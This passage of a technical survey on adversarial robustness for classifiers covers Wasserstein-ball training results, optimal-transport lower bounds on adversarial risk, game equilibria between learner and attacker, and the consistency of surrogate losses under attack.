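|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| $W_2$ penalty, separate ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| $W_2$ penalty, multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| $W_2$ penalty, convex-gradient map | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |

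On its face, this is the best evidence for finite-$p$ training. The gain over ordinary adversarial training is 7.5 points under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy improves as well. The two new methods also had higher accuracy than ordinary adversarial training on images with noise, blur or weather effects, and on two newly collected test sets. (On the new test sets, a network with no adversarial training still did best.)

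However, the pointwise baseline looks weak. RobustBench lists a ResNet-50 from 2019, trained with ordinary adversarial training, that keeps about 69% accuracy under AutoAttack at this radius, with similar clean accuracy. The new methods also took about six times as long to train as the baseline, which might have done better with the same computing time.

It is also unclear whether wasted distance explains the gain. If all inputs are at least 2ε apart and none moves farther than ε, no exchange of destinations can shorten the total, so every such attack is cyclically monotone. CIFAR-10 photographs are usually much farther apart than that. Two photographs whose pixel values differ by 0.1 are 5.5 apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, 11 times the test radius. The paper's measurements are consistent with this. Ordinary adversarial training wasted an average squared distance of 0.0008, which is about 0.3%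 of the total if its attacks moved images by 0.5. An older method with an entropic penalty wasted seven times as much but had slightly higher accuracy under AutoAttack. The learned map may help for some other reason, perhaps because it changes smoothly from one image to the next.

The argument applies to a penalty on squared distance, not to the $W_\infty$ cap. With ε = 0.6, a pointwise attacker can move 0 to 0.6 and 1 to 0.4. These moves cross, and swapping their destinations would shorten both. But the cap does not penalize distance within it, and the swap would leave the expected loss unchanged, so ordinary adversarial training does not discourage such crossings.

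### Balancing a pole

Both penalty methods have done well on the cart-pole task. Sinha and colleagues trained one controller normally and another against a penalised adversary who perturbs the state of the system, then tested both under changed physics. With a pole twice as heavy, the normal controller scored 150 steps and the robust one 334, out of a maximum of 400. With a pole half as long, the scores were 245 and 400, and with gravity five times as strong, they were 190 and 399. They did not compare the method with pointwise training, because the radius of its Wasserstein ball changed as the controller learned, so there was no fixed ε to match.

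In *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, the adversary changes the mass and length of the pole instead. The controller trained with the learned convex-gradient map kept the pole up longest in every condition, and the one trained with multi-start ascent came second. The gains were especially large for heavier poles, shorter poles and stronger gravity, all outside the training range. Sharing destinations should help here because each training example is a pair of numbers, so a batch covers the space densely and a bad case found from one example is often close to another example.

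## What is the lowest error any classifier can reach against this adversary?

If an attacker can move two inputs with different labels to the same point, no classifier can get both right. With two equally common classes, this fact alone determines the lowest adversarial risk any classifier can reach, even with full knowledge of the data distribution. A classifier that reaches this minimum risk is called an adversarial Bayes classifier.

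Suppose four inputs from class 0 lie on a line at 0, 1, 2 and 3, four from class 1 lie at 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5, and ε is 0.5. The attacker can move two inputs to the same point if they are at most 2ε = 1 apart, so it can pair 2 with 2.5 and 3 with 3.5. Every classifier errs on at least one input in each pair, so it gets at least two of the eight inputs wrong, or 25%. A classifier that predicts class 1 from 3 onwards achieves this, since the attacker can make it err only on 3 and 2.5. Pairing 3 with 2.5 instead would leave no other possible pair and show only that the error is at least 12.5%.

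### From pairs to a formula

Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the distributions of inputs in the two classes. Any coupling of them matches the mass of one class with the mass of the other. Define $D_\varepsilon$ as the smallest share of mass that a coupling has to match across more than 2ε:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \gamma\big(d(X_0,X_1)>2\varepsilon\big).$$

The lowest adversarial risk is then

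$$R^*_\varepsilon=\tfrac12\big(1-D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)\big).$$

In the example, half of each class has a partner within reach, so $D_\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the formula gives 25%. At $\varepsilon = 0$, $D_\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance, and the formula gives the lowest error without an attack.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal proved a version of this result in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019). Later that year, Pydi and Jog gave the following shorter proof in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

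Suppose a classifier predicts class 1 on a region $A$ and class 0 elsewhere. The attacker can make it err on any class 0 input in the enlarged region $A^\varepsilon$. A class 1 input is safe only if its whole ε-ball lies inside $A$. Writing $A^{-\varepsilon}$ for the set of such points, the adversarial risk is

$$\tfrac12\big[1-\big(p_1(A^{-\varepsilon})-p_0(A^{\varepsilon})\big)\big],$$

so the learner wants the difference in the inner brackets to be as large as possible.

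The proof now uses Strassen's theorem, which Volker Strassen published in 1965:

$$D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1)=\sup_B\big\{p_1(B)-p_0(B^{2\varepsilon})\big\}.$$

This is the duality result behind the coupling-free definition of $W_\infty$, with 2ε as the distance. The expression in brackets is the class 1 mass in $B$ minus the class 0 mass within 2ε of $B$. For finite samples, the result amounts to König's theorem on matchings.

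It remains to show that the learner's best difference equals Strassen's largest excess. Given a region $B$, let the classifier predict class 1 on $A=B^\varepsilon$. Every point of $B$ is then safe, and $A^\varepsilon=B^{2\varepsilon}$, so the learner's difference is at least the excess of $B$. Conversely, given a classifier's region $A$, let $B=A^{-\varepsilon}$. Then $B^\varepsilon$ lies inside $A$, so $B^{2\varepsilon}$ lies inside $A^\varepsilon$, and the excess of $B$ is at least the learner's difference.

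This also gives a way to build the classifier. In the example, the best $B$ consists of 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. It contains three quarters of class 1, and the only class 0 input within 1 of it is 3, which makes up a quarter of that class. The excess is therefore 0.5. Enlarging $B$ to include every point within 0.5 of it gives a classifier that predicts class 1 between 3 and 6.

### The attacker moves first

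So far the learner has chosen a classifier and the attacker has responded. Now reverse the order. The attacker picks a distribution $Q_0$ from the $W_\infty$ ball around $p_0$ and another, $Q_1$, from the ball around $p_1$. The learner sees both and picks a region $A$. This is a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains exactly what the learner loses, namely the error

$$\tfrac12\big[Q_0(A)+Q_1(A^c)\big],$$

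where $A^c$ is everything outside $A$. Once the attacker has committed, the learner faces an ordinary classification problem whose lowest error is $\tfrac12(1-\mathrm{TV}(Q_0,Q_1))$. The attacker therefore wants to make the two classes as alike as possible.

Moving second can never hurt a player, so an attacker who commits first causes an error of at most $R^*_\varepsilon$. Pydi and Jog show in their 2022 paper that this attacker can cause exactly that much, because

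$$\min_{Q_0,Q_1}\mathrm{TV}(Q_0,Q_1)=D_\varepsilon(p_0,p_1).$$

To see why, we first take any two distributions in the balls, which share 1 − TV of their mass. Each bit of this common mass came from a class 0 point and a class 1 point that were both within ε of it, and therefore within 2ε of each other. So $D_\varepsilon$ is at most the TV distance. For the other direction, we take the best coupling of $p_0$ and $p_1$, move both members of every pair within 2ε to their midpoint, and leave the rest in place. No mass moves farther than ε, and the TV distance between the two new distributions is at most $D_\varepsilon$.

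An attacker who commits first may need to split mass, which is never necessary against a fixed classifier. Suppose all of class 0 is at 0, class 1 is half at −1 and half at 1, and ε is 0.5. The attacker can move half of class 0 to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and move class 1 to the same two points. The two classes then have the same distribution, so the learner can do no better than 50% error. If the attacker had to move all of class 0 to a single point, only half of class 1 could be moved to that point, and the learner could reach 25% error.

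*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives similar formulas and suggests replacing adversarial training on normal data with normal training on adversarially modified data. This can fail in the example, because every classifier has an ordinary error of 50% on the attacked data, so training on that data cannot favor one over another. One such classifier predicts class 1 up to −0.5, class 0 from there to 0.5 inclusive, and class 1 beyond. Its adversarial error on the original data is 75%, because only the inputs at −1 are safe. *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) gives the full conditions for optimality. A classifier and a pair of distributions in the balls are both optimal exactly when the classifier has the lowest ordinary error on that pair and the pair is a worst attack on that classifier.

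### Two Gaussians

Let the classes be normal distributions on the line with means −1 and 1 and variance 1. The attacker can shift each class by ε towards the other, which moves the means to −(1 − ε) and 1 − ε. The best boundary between the shifted classes is 0, and the error there is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1 − ε.

| ε | Means after the attack | $D_\varepsilon$ | Lowest error |
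|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 and 1 | 0.683 | 15.9% |
| 0.25 | −0.75 and 0.75 | 0.547 | 22.7% |
| 0.5 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.383 | 30.9% |
| 0.75 | −0.25 and 0.25 | 0.197 | 40.1% |
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 50% |

Because of the shift, no classifier can have a lower adversarial error than the value in the table. The classifier with its boundary at 0 has exactly that error, so the shift and this classifier are both optimal. Showing this doesn't require a calculation over all possible attacks.

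The lowest error reaches 50% when ε is half the $W_\infty$ distance between the classes. That distance is 2 here, so this happens at ε = 1. Pydi and Jog prove the general result that $D_\varepsilon=0$ exactly when $W_\infty(p_0,p_1)\le2\varepsilon$. Beyond that radius, a classifier that looks sensible can do worse than always predicting the same class. At ε = 1.5, the boundary at 0 has an adversarial error of 69%, compared with 50% for the constant prediction.

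The boundary at 0 is also the best one without an attack, so up to ε = 1 robustness does not reduce accuracy on clean data. It can do so when the classes have different spreads. Suppose both means are 0 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The best classifier assigns inputs near 0 to the narrow class. According to Pydi and Jog's solution, the edges of that region move from ±1.36 without an attack to ±2.35 at ε = 0.5, and the lowest error rises from 33.9% to 45.5%. On clean data, the robust classifier errs 38.9% of the time.

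With many features, the lowest error also depends on the attacker's norm. Bhagoji and colleagues solve the case in which the two classes are Gaussians with opposite means and the same covariance, and show that a linear classifier is optimal. If the features are independent with variance 1, an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can erase any feature whose mean is within ε of 0. Suppose one feature has mean ±1 and a hundred others have mean ±0.1, with the signs depending on the class. Without an attack, the lowest error is 7.9%, and the hundred weak features together contribute as much as the strong one. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker with ε = 0.1 erases all the weak features and shrinks the strong one's mean to ±0.9, which raises the lowest error to 18.4%. An $\ell_2$ attacker with the same ε raises it only to 9.4%.

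### When does a best pair of strategies exist?

The game has a pure Nash equilibrium if there is a pair of distributions and a decision region such that neither player could do better by changing only their own choice. "Pure" means that neither player randomises. Pydi and Jog prove that the order of moves makes no difference in any of the following settings, but their guarantees about optimal choices differ between settings.

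| Input space | Class frequencies | Worst pair exists | Best classifier exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, with any norm | Any | Yes | Yes |
| Has midpoints | Equal | Yes | Not guaranteed |
| Has midpoints | Unequal | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Where the table has no guarantee, both players can still get as close to an equilibrium as they like.

For Euclidean space the proof uses a property of the worst-case probability $v(A)=p(A^\varepsilon)$:

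$$v(A\cup B)+v(A\cap B)\le v(A)+v(B).$$

This property holds because a point within ε of $A\cup B$ is within ε of $A$ or of $B$, and a point within ε of $A\cap B$ is within ε of both. Huber and Strassen showed in 1973 that testing problems with this property have a worst pair of distributions and a best test.

The construction of the worst pair needs the midpoint property, which requires every two points to have a third point exactly halfway between them. Pydi and Jog state the formula for $R^*_\varepsilon$ without this condition, but the formula can fail when the condition doesn't hold. For example, in a space with only two points, one unit apart and one for each class, an attacker with ε = 0.6 can't move anything, so the lowest error is zero. But the points are within 2ε = 1.2 of each other, so $D_\varepsilon$ is zero and the formula gives 50%. Bhagoji and colleagues avoid the problem by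 matching two inputs only if some point is within the attacker's reach from both. For digital images with whole-number pixel values and a whole-number $\ell_\infty$ budget, this rule gives the same matches as the 2ε rule.

When one class is more common than the other, the lowest error is the largest amount of probability in the rarer class that a coupling can match with an equal amount in the more common class at distances of at most 2ε. Pydi and Jog prove this with a version of Strassen's theorem for unequal masses. If the Gaussian class at −1 is three times as common as the one at 1, the lowest error is 12.7% without an attack and 22.3% at ε = 0.5. It cannot exceed 25%, because always predicting the more common class gives an error of 25%.

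### Penalties, randomised classifiers and more classes

The equilibrium depends on the hard cap on perturbations. Pydi and Jog contrast their result with a 2020 result by Pinot and co-workers, in which the attacker incurs a penalty for perturbing the data and no pure equilibrium exists.

This can happen, for example, when class 0 is at 0, class 1 is at 1, ε = 1, and the attacker is penalized 0.1 for each unit of mass moved. If the classifier always predicts class 0, the attacker gains nothing by moving the data and leaves it alone, but then the learner can do better by switching to a perfect classifier. If the classifier leaves both classes open to attack, the attacker makes it misclassify every input, and the learner can do better by reversing every prediction. No classifier can make both classes safe, so one player always has a reason to change strategy.

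The game has an equilibrium in randomised strategies. The attacker moves half of each class to the other's position, so the learner can only guess. The error is 50%, and the penalty reduces the attacker's payoff to 45%. The learner can keep the payoff from exceeding 45% by predicting the home class with probability 55% at 0 and at 1, and guessing evenly elsewhere. A deterministic classifier chosen in advance would allow a payoff of 50%. Meunier and co-workers proved in 2021 that, under their conditions, such mixed equilibria also exist for randomised classifiers against the usual capped attacker.

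With three or more classes, randomising can help the learner even when there is a hard cap ε on how far the attacker can move each point. Suppose three equally common classes sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of Euclidean length 2ε. The attacker can move any two classes to the midpoint between them, but no point is within ε of all three corners. A deterministic classifier that protects one class leaves the other two open to attack, so its adversarial error is at least two thirds. A classifier that chooses evenly between the two nearest classes at each midpoint has an error of one half. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can force this error by sending half of each class to each of its two neighbouring midpoints.

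In *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim handle any number of classes by coupling them all at once. The attacker sorts the mass into groups that have at most one member from each class and whose members can all reach a common point. The learner can get only one member of each group right, so the attacker wants as few groups as possible. Checking classes two at a time isn't enough, as the triangle shows. Groups are easier to form in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because any points that are pairwise within 2ε can all reach a common point.

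### Bounds for image datasets

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest error for pairs of classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which in CIFAR-10 are cats and horses. They marked every pair of images at most 2ε apart in the $\ell_2$ norm, then used a standard matching algorithm to find the largest set of these pairs in which no image appears twice.

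They compared these bounds with the error of adversarially trained networks under PGD attack on the same data. The networks had 99.9% clean accuracy on the two MNIST-style tasks and 97% on CIFAR-10. At small radii they did better than guessing, but their error was above the bound, and the gap grew with the radius. Training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The gap was widest on CIFAR-10, even though the adversary needed a much larger radius there than on the other two datasets to reduce the best possible classifier to guessing.

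For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bounds are even lower. Pydi and Jog matched classes 3 and 5 (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10) and got a bound of zero for every radius up to 40/255, five times the usual test radius. They report very similar results for other pairs of classes. If the adversary cannot perturb any two images with different labels into the same image, the bound for all ten classes is also zero. Frank cites a network with 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the best network tested by Le and colleagues kept 73.82%. Overlap between the images in the dataset does not explain these networks' remaining errors.

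Overlap between the true class distributions might force every classifier to make errors, and a bound computed from a finite sample can miss this completely. Suppose every image is random noise, with each pixel value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a coin toss decides its label. No classifier can have an expected error below 50% on new images. But in a sample of 5,000 images per class, every two images will almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in some pixel, so the computed bound is zero for every ε up to 0.45, or about 115/255. A bound of zero means only that some classifier could memorise the sample robustly, by giving everything within ε of an image that image's label.

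$D_\varepsilon$ is convex in the pair of distributions, so by Jensen's inequality its expected value on a sample is at least its true value. The bound computed from a sample is therefore too low on average. A bound well above zero is more informative, because no classifier can do better on that sample.

Pydi and Jog tried to get more realistic bounds by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud, which amounts to adding random noise to the data. With a standard deviation σ equal to half the average distance between images of the two classes, the lower bound for CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3 rises from zero to 25%. Working back from the 25%, σ must be roughly 9 in each pixel value. Pixel values normally run from 0 to 1, so this much noise would make any photograph unrecognisable. Two clouds whose centres are 2σ apart already overlap enough for a 15.9% error without an attack, as in the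 one-dimensional example, so we can learn little about clean images from the bound.

Trained networks may also fall short of the bound because they have to learn from limited data. Bhagoji and colleagues derive the lowest expected error of any learning rule when the classes are Gaussians with unknown opposite means. Suppose there are 1,000 independent features with variance 1, the means are themselves random with a standard deviation of 0.1, and an $\ell_\infty$ attacker has ε = 0.05. Their formula then gives approximately these errors:

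| Training examples | No attack | With attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 43% |
| 100 | 1.3% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 2.8% |
| Unlimited | 0.08% | 2.0% |

With 100 examples, the best learner's error is within about 1.2 percentage points of the limit on clean data but 10 points above it under attack. The attack cancels most of the useful information in each feature, so small errors in the estimated means matter much more.

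## Does minimising a training loss over the ball also minimise classification error?

Training minimises a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, but the goal is usually a low error rate. Without an attacker, minimising the standard convex losses also minimises the error. Under a $W_\infty$ adversary this can fail, depending on the data. Some non-convex losses keep this guarantee for every data distribution if training can search over all possible classifiers, but even with these losses, the one of two imperfect models with the lower loss can have the higher error.

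### Consistency without an attacker

As with linear classifiers, the labels are +1 and −1, and the prediction is the sign of a score $f(x)$. The loss is $g(yf(x))$, where $g$ is continuous, nonnegative and nonincreasing, and $g(s)$ tends to zero as $s$ grows. The logistic loss $g(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$ and the hinge loss $g(s)=\max(1-s,0)$ have these properties and are also convex.

A loss is consistent if, whenever the average loss of a sequence of score functions approaches its lowest possible value, the error rate also approaches its lowest possible value. These lowest values are taken over all measurable functions, not just those a particular network can represent.

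Without an attacker, we can choose the score at each input separately. If the label at $x$ is +1 with probability $\eta$, a score $s$ has expected loss $\eta g(s)+(1-\eta)g(-s)$. For the logistic loss and $\eta = 0.7$, the best score is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, which is positive and so predicts the more likely label. At $\eta = 0.5$ the best score is 0, and a slight deviation in training can change the prediction, but this doesn't affect the classification error because both labels are equally likely. Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, recall the general rule that a convex loss differentiable at 0 is consistent exactly when its derivative there is negative.

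An attacker breaks this separation, because the worst loss at an input depends on the scores at all the points within ε of it.

### How scores near zero go wrong

*Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification* (2020) argued against convex losses for linear models under attack. Meunier and colleagues then proved that no convex loss is consistent against an attacker for every data distribution, even when training can choose any classifier. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (Frank and Niles-Weed, 2023) gives a simple version of the counterexample.

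Suppose the two classes are equally common, both are spread evenly over the interval from −1 to 1, and ε is 2. The inputs carry no information about the labels, so the lowest possible error is 50%, and always predicting the same label achieves it. Suppose a classifier instead gives the point 0 a score of $1/n$ and every other point a score of $-1/n$. From any input, the attacker can reach both a positive and a negative score, so the adversarial error is 100%.

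The loss on every attacked input is $g(-1/n)$. For the logistic loss, this is 0.744 for n = 10 and 0.698 for n = 100, and it tends to log 2, or 0.693, as n grows. No score function can do better than 0.693, because that is the lowest expected loss on coin-flip labels even without an attack. The average loss therefore approaches its minimum while the error stays at 100%.

### The attacker's side of the problem

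To find out which losses avoid this failure, Frank and Niles-Weed use a game like the one for the zero-one loss, in which the attacker commits to a distribution first. Let $Q$ be a distribution in the $W_\infty$ ball around the data, and let $\eta_Q(x)$ be the probability under $Q$ that the label at $x$ is +1. Once $Q$ is fixed, the learner can choose the best score at each point, which leaves an expected loss of

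$$G(\eta)=\inf_s\big\{\eta g(s)+(1-\eta)g(-s)\big\}$$

at a point where the label is +1 with probability η. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove that the order of moves again makes no difference:

$$\inf_f\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}g(yf(x'))\Big]=\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[G(\eta_Q(x))\big].$$

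For the logistic loss, $G(\eta)$ is the entropy of the label, so the attacker tries to make the labels as hard as possible to predict from the inputs.

Some distribution $Q^*$ in the ball attains the supremum, and it is a worst-case attack against every score function that minimises the adversarial loss. Frank and Niles-Weed suggest that this may explain transfer attacks, in which adversarial examples made for one network also fool another. The explanation is plausible, though trained networks do not minimise the loss exactly.

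### Losses that work for every distribution

The characterisation that Frank and Niles-Weed derive from this is short. A loss is adversarially consistent for every data distribution exactly when

$$\inf_s\ \tfrac12\big[g(s)+g(-s)\big]<g(0).$$

In other words, when the label is a coin flip, choosing a side must give a lower expected loss than a score of 0. No convex loss satisfies this, since the average of $g(s)$ and $g(-s)$ is then at least $g(0)$. The truncated margin loss

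$$g(s)=\min\{1,\max(1-s/\rho,\,0)\}$$

does satisfy it. This loss is 1 for every wrong prediction and falls in a straight line to 0 as the score rises from 0 to ρ. A score of ρ therefore has an expected loss of ½ on a coin flip, while a score of 0 has a loss of 1.

The table gives the expected value of several losses when the label is a coin flip. The margin loss has ρ = 1, and the shifted sigmoid is $1/(1+e^{s-1})$.

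| Loss | Score 0 | Score 1 | Score 3 | Infimum | Consistent under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.69 | 0.81 | 1.55 | 0.69 | No |
| Hinge | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid, $1/(1+e^s)$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Shifted sigmoid | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Truncated margin | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |

Giving up convexity isn't enough, since the ordinary sigmoid loss is non-convex but still not consistent. Meunier and colleagues proposed the shifted sigmoid and conjectured that it was consistent, which the theorem confirms.

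In the counterexample, the tiny scores now have a margin loss close to 1, while a constant score of 1 has an average loss of ½, so the bad sequence's loss no longer approaches the minimum.

### Why the condition is enough

Take a sequence $f_n$ whose adversarial loss approaches its minimum, and let $Q^*$ be a best attack. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sup_{x'}g(yf_n(x'))\Big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\big[g(yf_n(x))\big]\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{Q^*}\big[G(\eta_{Q^*}(x))\big],$$

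and the last expression is the minimum that the first one approaches. Both gaps therefore shrink to zero. This means that $f_n$ comes close to minimising the ordinary loss on the attacked data, and that $Q^*$ comes close to being a worst attack on $f_n$.

The condition on $g$ also implies consistency without an attacker, so $f_n$ comes close to the lowest ordinary error on $Q^*$. We still have to check that $Q^*$ causes almost as many errors as the worst attack on $f_n$. $Q^*$ might move an input labelled +1 to a point with score 0.001 when a point with score −0.001 was also within reach. The loss is almost the same at both points, but only the second is misclassified.

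The condition rules this out. It implies that for some $c>0$, every score between $-c$ and $c$ has an expected loss at least a fixed amount above the best one, whatever η is. Since $f_n$ is nearly optimal on $Q^*$, the share of attacked data with such scores must tend to zero. If the attacker can move an input labelled +1 to a point with a score of 0 or less, the worst loss for that input is at least $g(0)$, so $Q^*$ must move nearly all such inputs to points where the loss is about $g(0)$ or more. The scores at those points are at most $c$, and almost none lie between $-c$ and $c$, so nearly all are below $-c$ and the inputs are misclassified. The same argument works for the other label.

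For the truncated margin loss, Frank and Niles-Weed also give a shorter proof that provides a rate. This loss is never below the zero-one loss, and both have $G(\eta)=\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, so the lowest adversarial margin loss equals the lowest adversarial error. Subtracting this minimum from both shows that a classifier's excess adversarial error is at most its excess adversarial margin loss. If the average adversarial margin loss is within 0.03 of its minimum, the adversarial error is within 3 percentage points of its own minimum.

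### When convex losses are safe

The counterexample uses two identical classes, which is unusual. Frank therefore asks when a convex loss is consistent under attack for a particular distribution. If the distribution has a density, a convex loss that is consistent without an attacker is also consistent under attack exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.

Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if every choice of predictions on the inputs where they disagree still gives an adversarial Bayes classifier. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy if every pair of adversarial Bayes classifiers is equivalent up to degeneracy.

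Frank gives an example in which such disagreement is harmless. One tenth of the data are labelled −1 and spread evenly between −0.25 and 0.25. The rest are labelled +1 and fill the remainder of the interval from −1 to 1. With ε = 0.2, always predicting +1 is optimal and has a robust error of 10%. Changing the predictions between −0.05 and 0.05 doesn't affect this error, because an attack can still move every input labelled −1 to a point where the prediction is +1, and it can't move any input labelled +1 into that interval.

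The disagreement does matter in another of her examples, where the inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 1 and the label is +1 with probability ¼ to the left of 0 and ¾ to the right. With ε = 0.1, predicting +1 above a threshold gives the lowest possible robust error, 32.5%, for any threshold between −0.1 and 0.1. But the predictions within that interval can't be chosen arbitrarily. A classifier that predicts +1 throughout the interval except at the single point 0.1 has a robust error of 40%, because an attack can now move every +1 input between 0 and 0.2 to that point, where it is misclassified.

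The logistic loss does not prevent this. Its minimum adversarial value is 0.619, reached with scores of −0.88 to the left of the strip, 0.88 to the right and 0 inside. (A function with one negative score to the left of a threshold and one positive score to the right has an adversarial loss of at least 0.629.) Changing the scores inside the strip from 0 to tiny positive or negative values barely changes the loss, but their signs determine whether the error is 32.5% or 40%.

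No input in this example was ambiguous before the attack. The best attack moves equal numbers of −1 inputs from just left of 0 and +1 inputs from just right of 0 into the strip, so 15% of the attacked data lie at inputs where both labels are equally likely. For data with a density, Frank proves that uniqueness up to degeneracy holds if and only if the zero-one game has a best attack that creates no such inputs.

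For the two Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 and equal variance, the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy when ε < 1. When ε ≥ 1, always predicting +1 and always predicting −1 are both optimal, and minimising a convex loss can fail to minimise adversarial classification error. For Gaussians with the same mean and different variances, the classifier is unique up to degeneracy for every ε. Frank works out these examples in one dimension, and no general method yet exists for checking uniqueness in higher dimensions. If the two classes are more than 2ε apart, losses that are consistent without an attacker remain consistent with one, whether or not the data have a density.

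### From excess loss to excess error

Consistency concerns a limit that no training run reaches. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, bounds the error before the limit. Suppose that, after some best attack for the surrogate loss, the probability of label +1 is at least α away from ½ at almost every input. Then

$$\text{excess error}\ \le\ \frac{3+\sqrt5}{2}\cdot\frac{\text{excess loss}}{g(0)-G(\frac12-\alpha)},$$

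where both excesses are measured under attack.

For the logistic loss, the factor multiplying the excess loss is about 7 for α = 0.4, 20 for α = 0.25 and 520 for α = 0.05. If the excess loss is 0.01, the excess error is therefore at most about 7 percentage points for α = 0.4 and about 20 for α = 0.25. For α = 0.05 the bound is above 100 percentage points, so it gives no useful limit.

The value of α must hold for the attacked data. In the strip example, it is 0.25 for the original data and zero after the attack. If we separate the two halves of that distribution by a gap of at least 2ε, the attacker can no longer mix them. Leaving the data in place is then a best attack, so the bound holds with α = 0.25.

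For losses that satisfy the condition of Frank and Niles-Weed, setting α to zero gives a bound that holds for every distribution. For the truncated margin loss, this bound has a factor of 5.2, while the direct proof gives 1, so the general constant is probably not the best possible.

Frank also bounds the excess error for convex losses when uniqueness holds but no positive α exists, as with the equal-variance Gaussians. This bound depends on how much of the attacked data is almost equally likely to have either label, and it weakens as ε approaches half the distance between the means. It proves convergence but is very loose. For the logistic loss and an excess loss of 0.01, one of its terms alone allows an excess error of 35 percentage points.

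A simpler bound holds without any assumption about the data. Every error has a loss of at least $g(0)$, so the robust error is at most the average adversarial loss divided by $g(0)$. If the average adversarial logistic loss is 0.07, the robust error can't exceed about 10%. When a perfect robust classifier exists, this bound is enough to show that the robust error goes to zero as the adversarial loss does.

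### Ranking two imperfect models

Researchers also use losses to compare models, and here Le and colleagues prove a more sweeping negative result. They ask which losses always rank models in the same order as robust error does, for every finite dataset, every positive radius and every pair of models. For any $p$ from 1 to ∞, the only such losses have the form

$$\ell(y,f(x))=b_y+a\cdot\mathbf 1[\text{wrong}],\qquad a>0,$$

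which is the zero-one loss, rescaled and with a constant added for each label. The constants are harmless because the adversary cannot change the label frequencies.

The proof first shows that the loss must be the same for all correct scores. If it were lower for confident correct scores than for less confident ones, a model that was confident on most inputs and wrong on a few could have a lower average loss than a model that was always right but less confident. Similar comparisons show that the loss must also be constant over wrong scores and that the penalty $a$ must be the same for every label. The proof extends to a positive radius by placing the data points so far apart that a $W_\infty$ adversary can't move any of them to a place where the scores differ.

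Their other theorem shows that, for cross-entropy and many other losses and at every positive radius, a model with robust error arbitrarily close to 100% can have a lower worst-case loss than a model with zero robust error.

The construction for $W_\infty$ needs only two data points, both labelled +1, with 90% of the data at 0 and 10% at 3ε. Model A's score is 5 everywhere except at ε, where it is −0.01. The attacker can move the data at 0 to ε, but not the data at 3ε. Model B's score is 0.01 everywhere, and model C's is 5 everywhere.

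| Model | Robust error | Adversarial logistic loss | Adversarial margin loss (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.629 | 0.90 |
| B | 0% | 0.688 | 0.99 |
| C | 0% | 0.007 | 0 |

Both losses rank A ahead of B, even though the truncated margin loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution. This does not contradict the theorem of Frank and Niles-Weed, because consistency only concerns models whose loss approaches the minimum, and the losses of A and B are far from it. Model C, whose loss is near the minimum, makes no errors.

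Le and colleagues looked for such reversals among real networks by comparing an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight others. For each network, they maximised the error and the cross-entropy separately over the same candidate attacks. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the ResNet-18 under these attacks, for $p$ = 1, 2 and ∞.

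They also built more extreme cases, each using a single unmodified test image as the whole dataset. In each pair of networks, one misclassified the image but had the lower cross-entropy, while the other correctly classified the image and every attacked version that the search had found. Because Le and colleagues selected the images to produce this reversal, these cases show that it can happen in trained networks, but not how often.

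With ten classes, ordinary scores can produce a reversal like this. A network that gives the right label a probability of 45% and another label 46% misclassifies the input with a cross-entropy of 0.80, while a network that gives the right label 30% and every other label less classifies it correctly with a higher cross-entropy of 1.20.

### Choosing a loss in practice

The consistency results favour a truncated or shifted loss over cross-entropy, but two considerations weaken the case for switching. The truncated margin loss is flat wherever the prediction is wrong, so it gives gradient descent no signal from the examples that most need correcting, while cross-entropy does. Minimising cross-entropy also minimises classification error in the limit when the classes are more than 2ε apart, as appears to be the case for the CIFAR-10 images at the usual radius.

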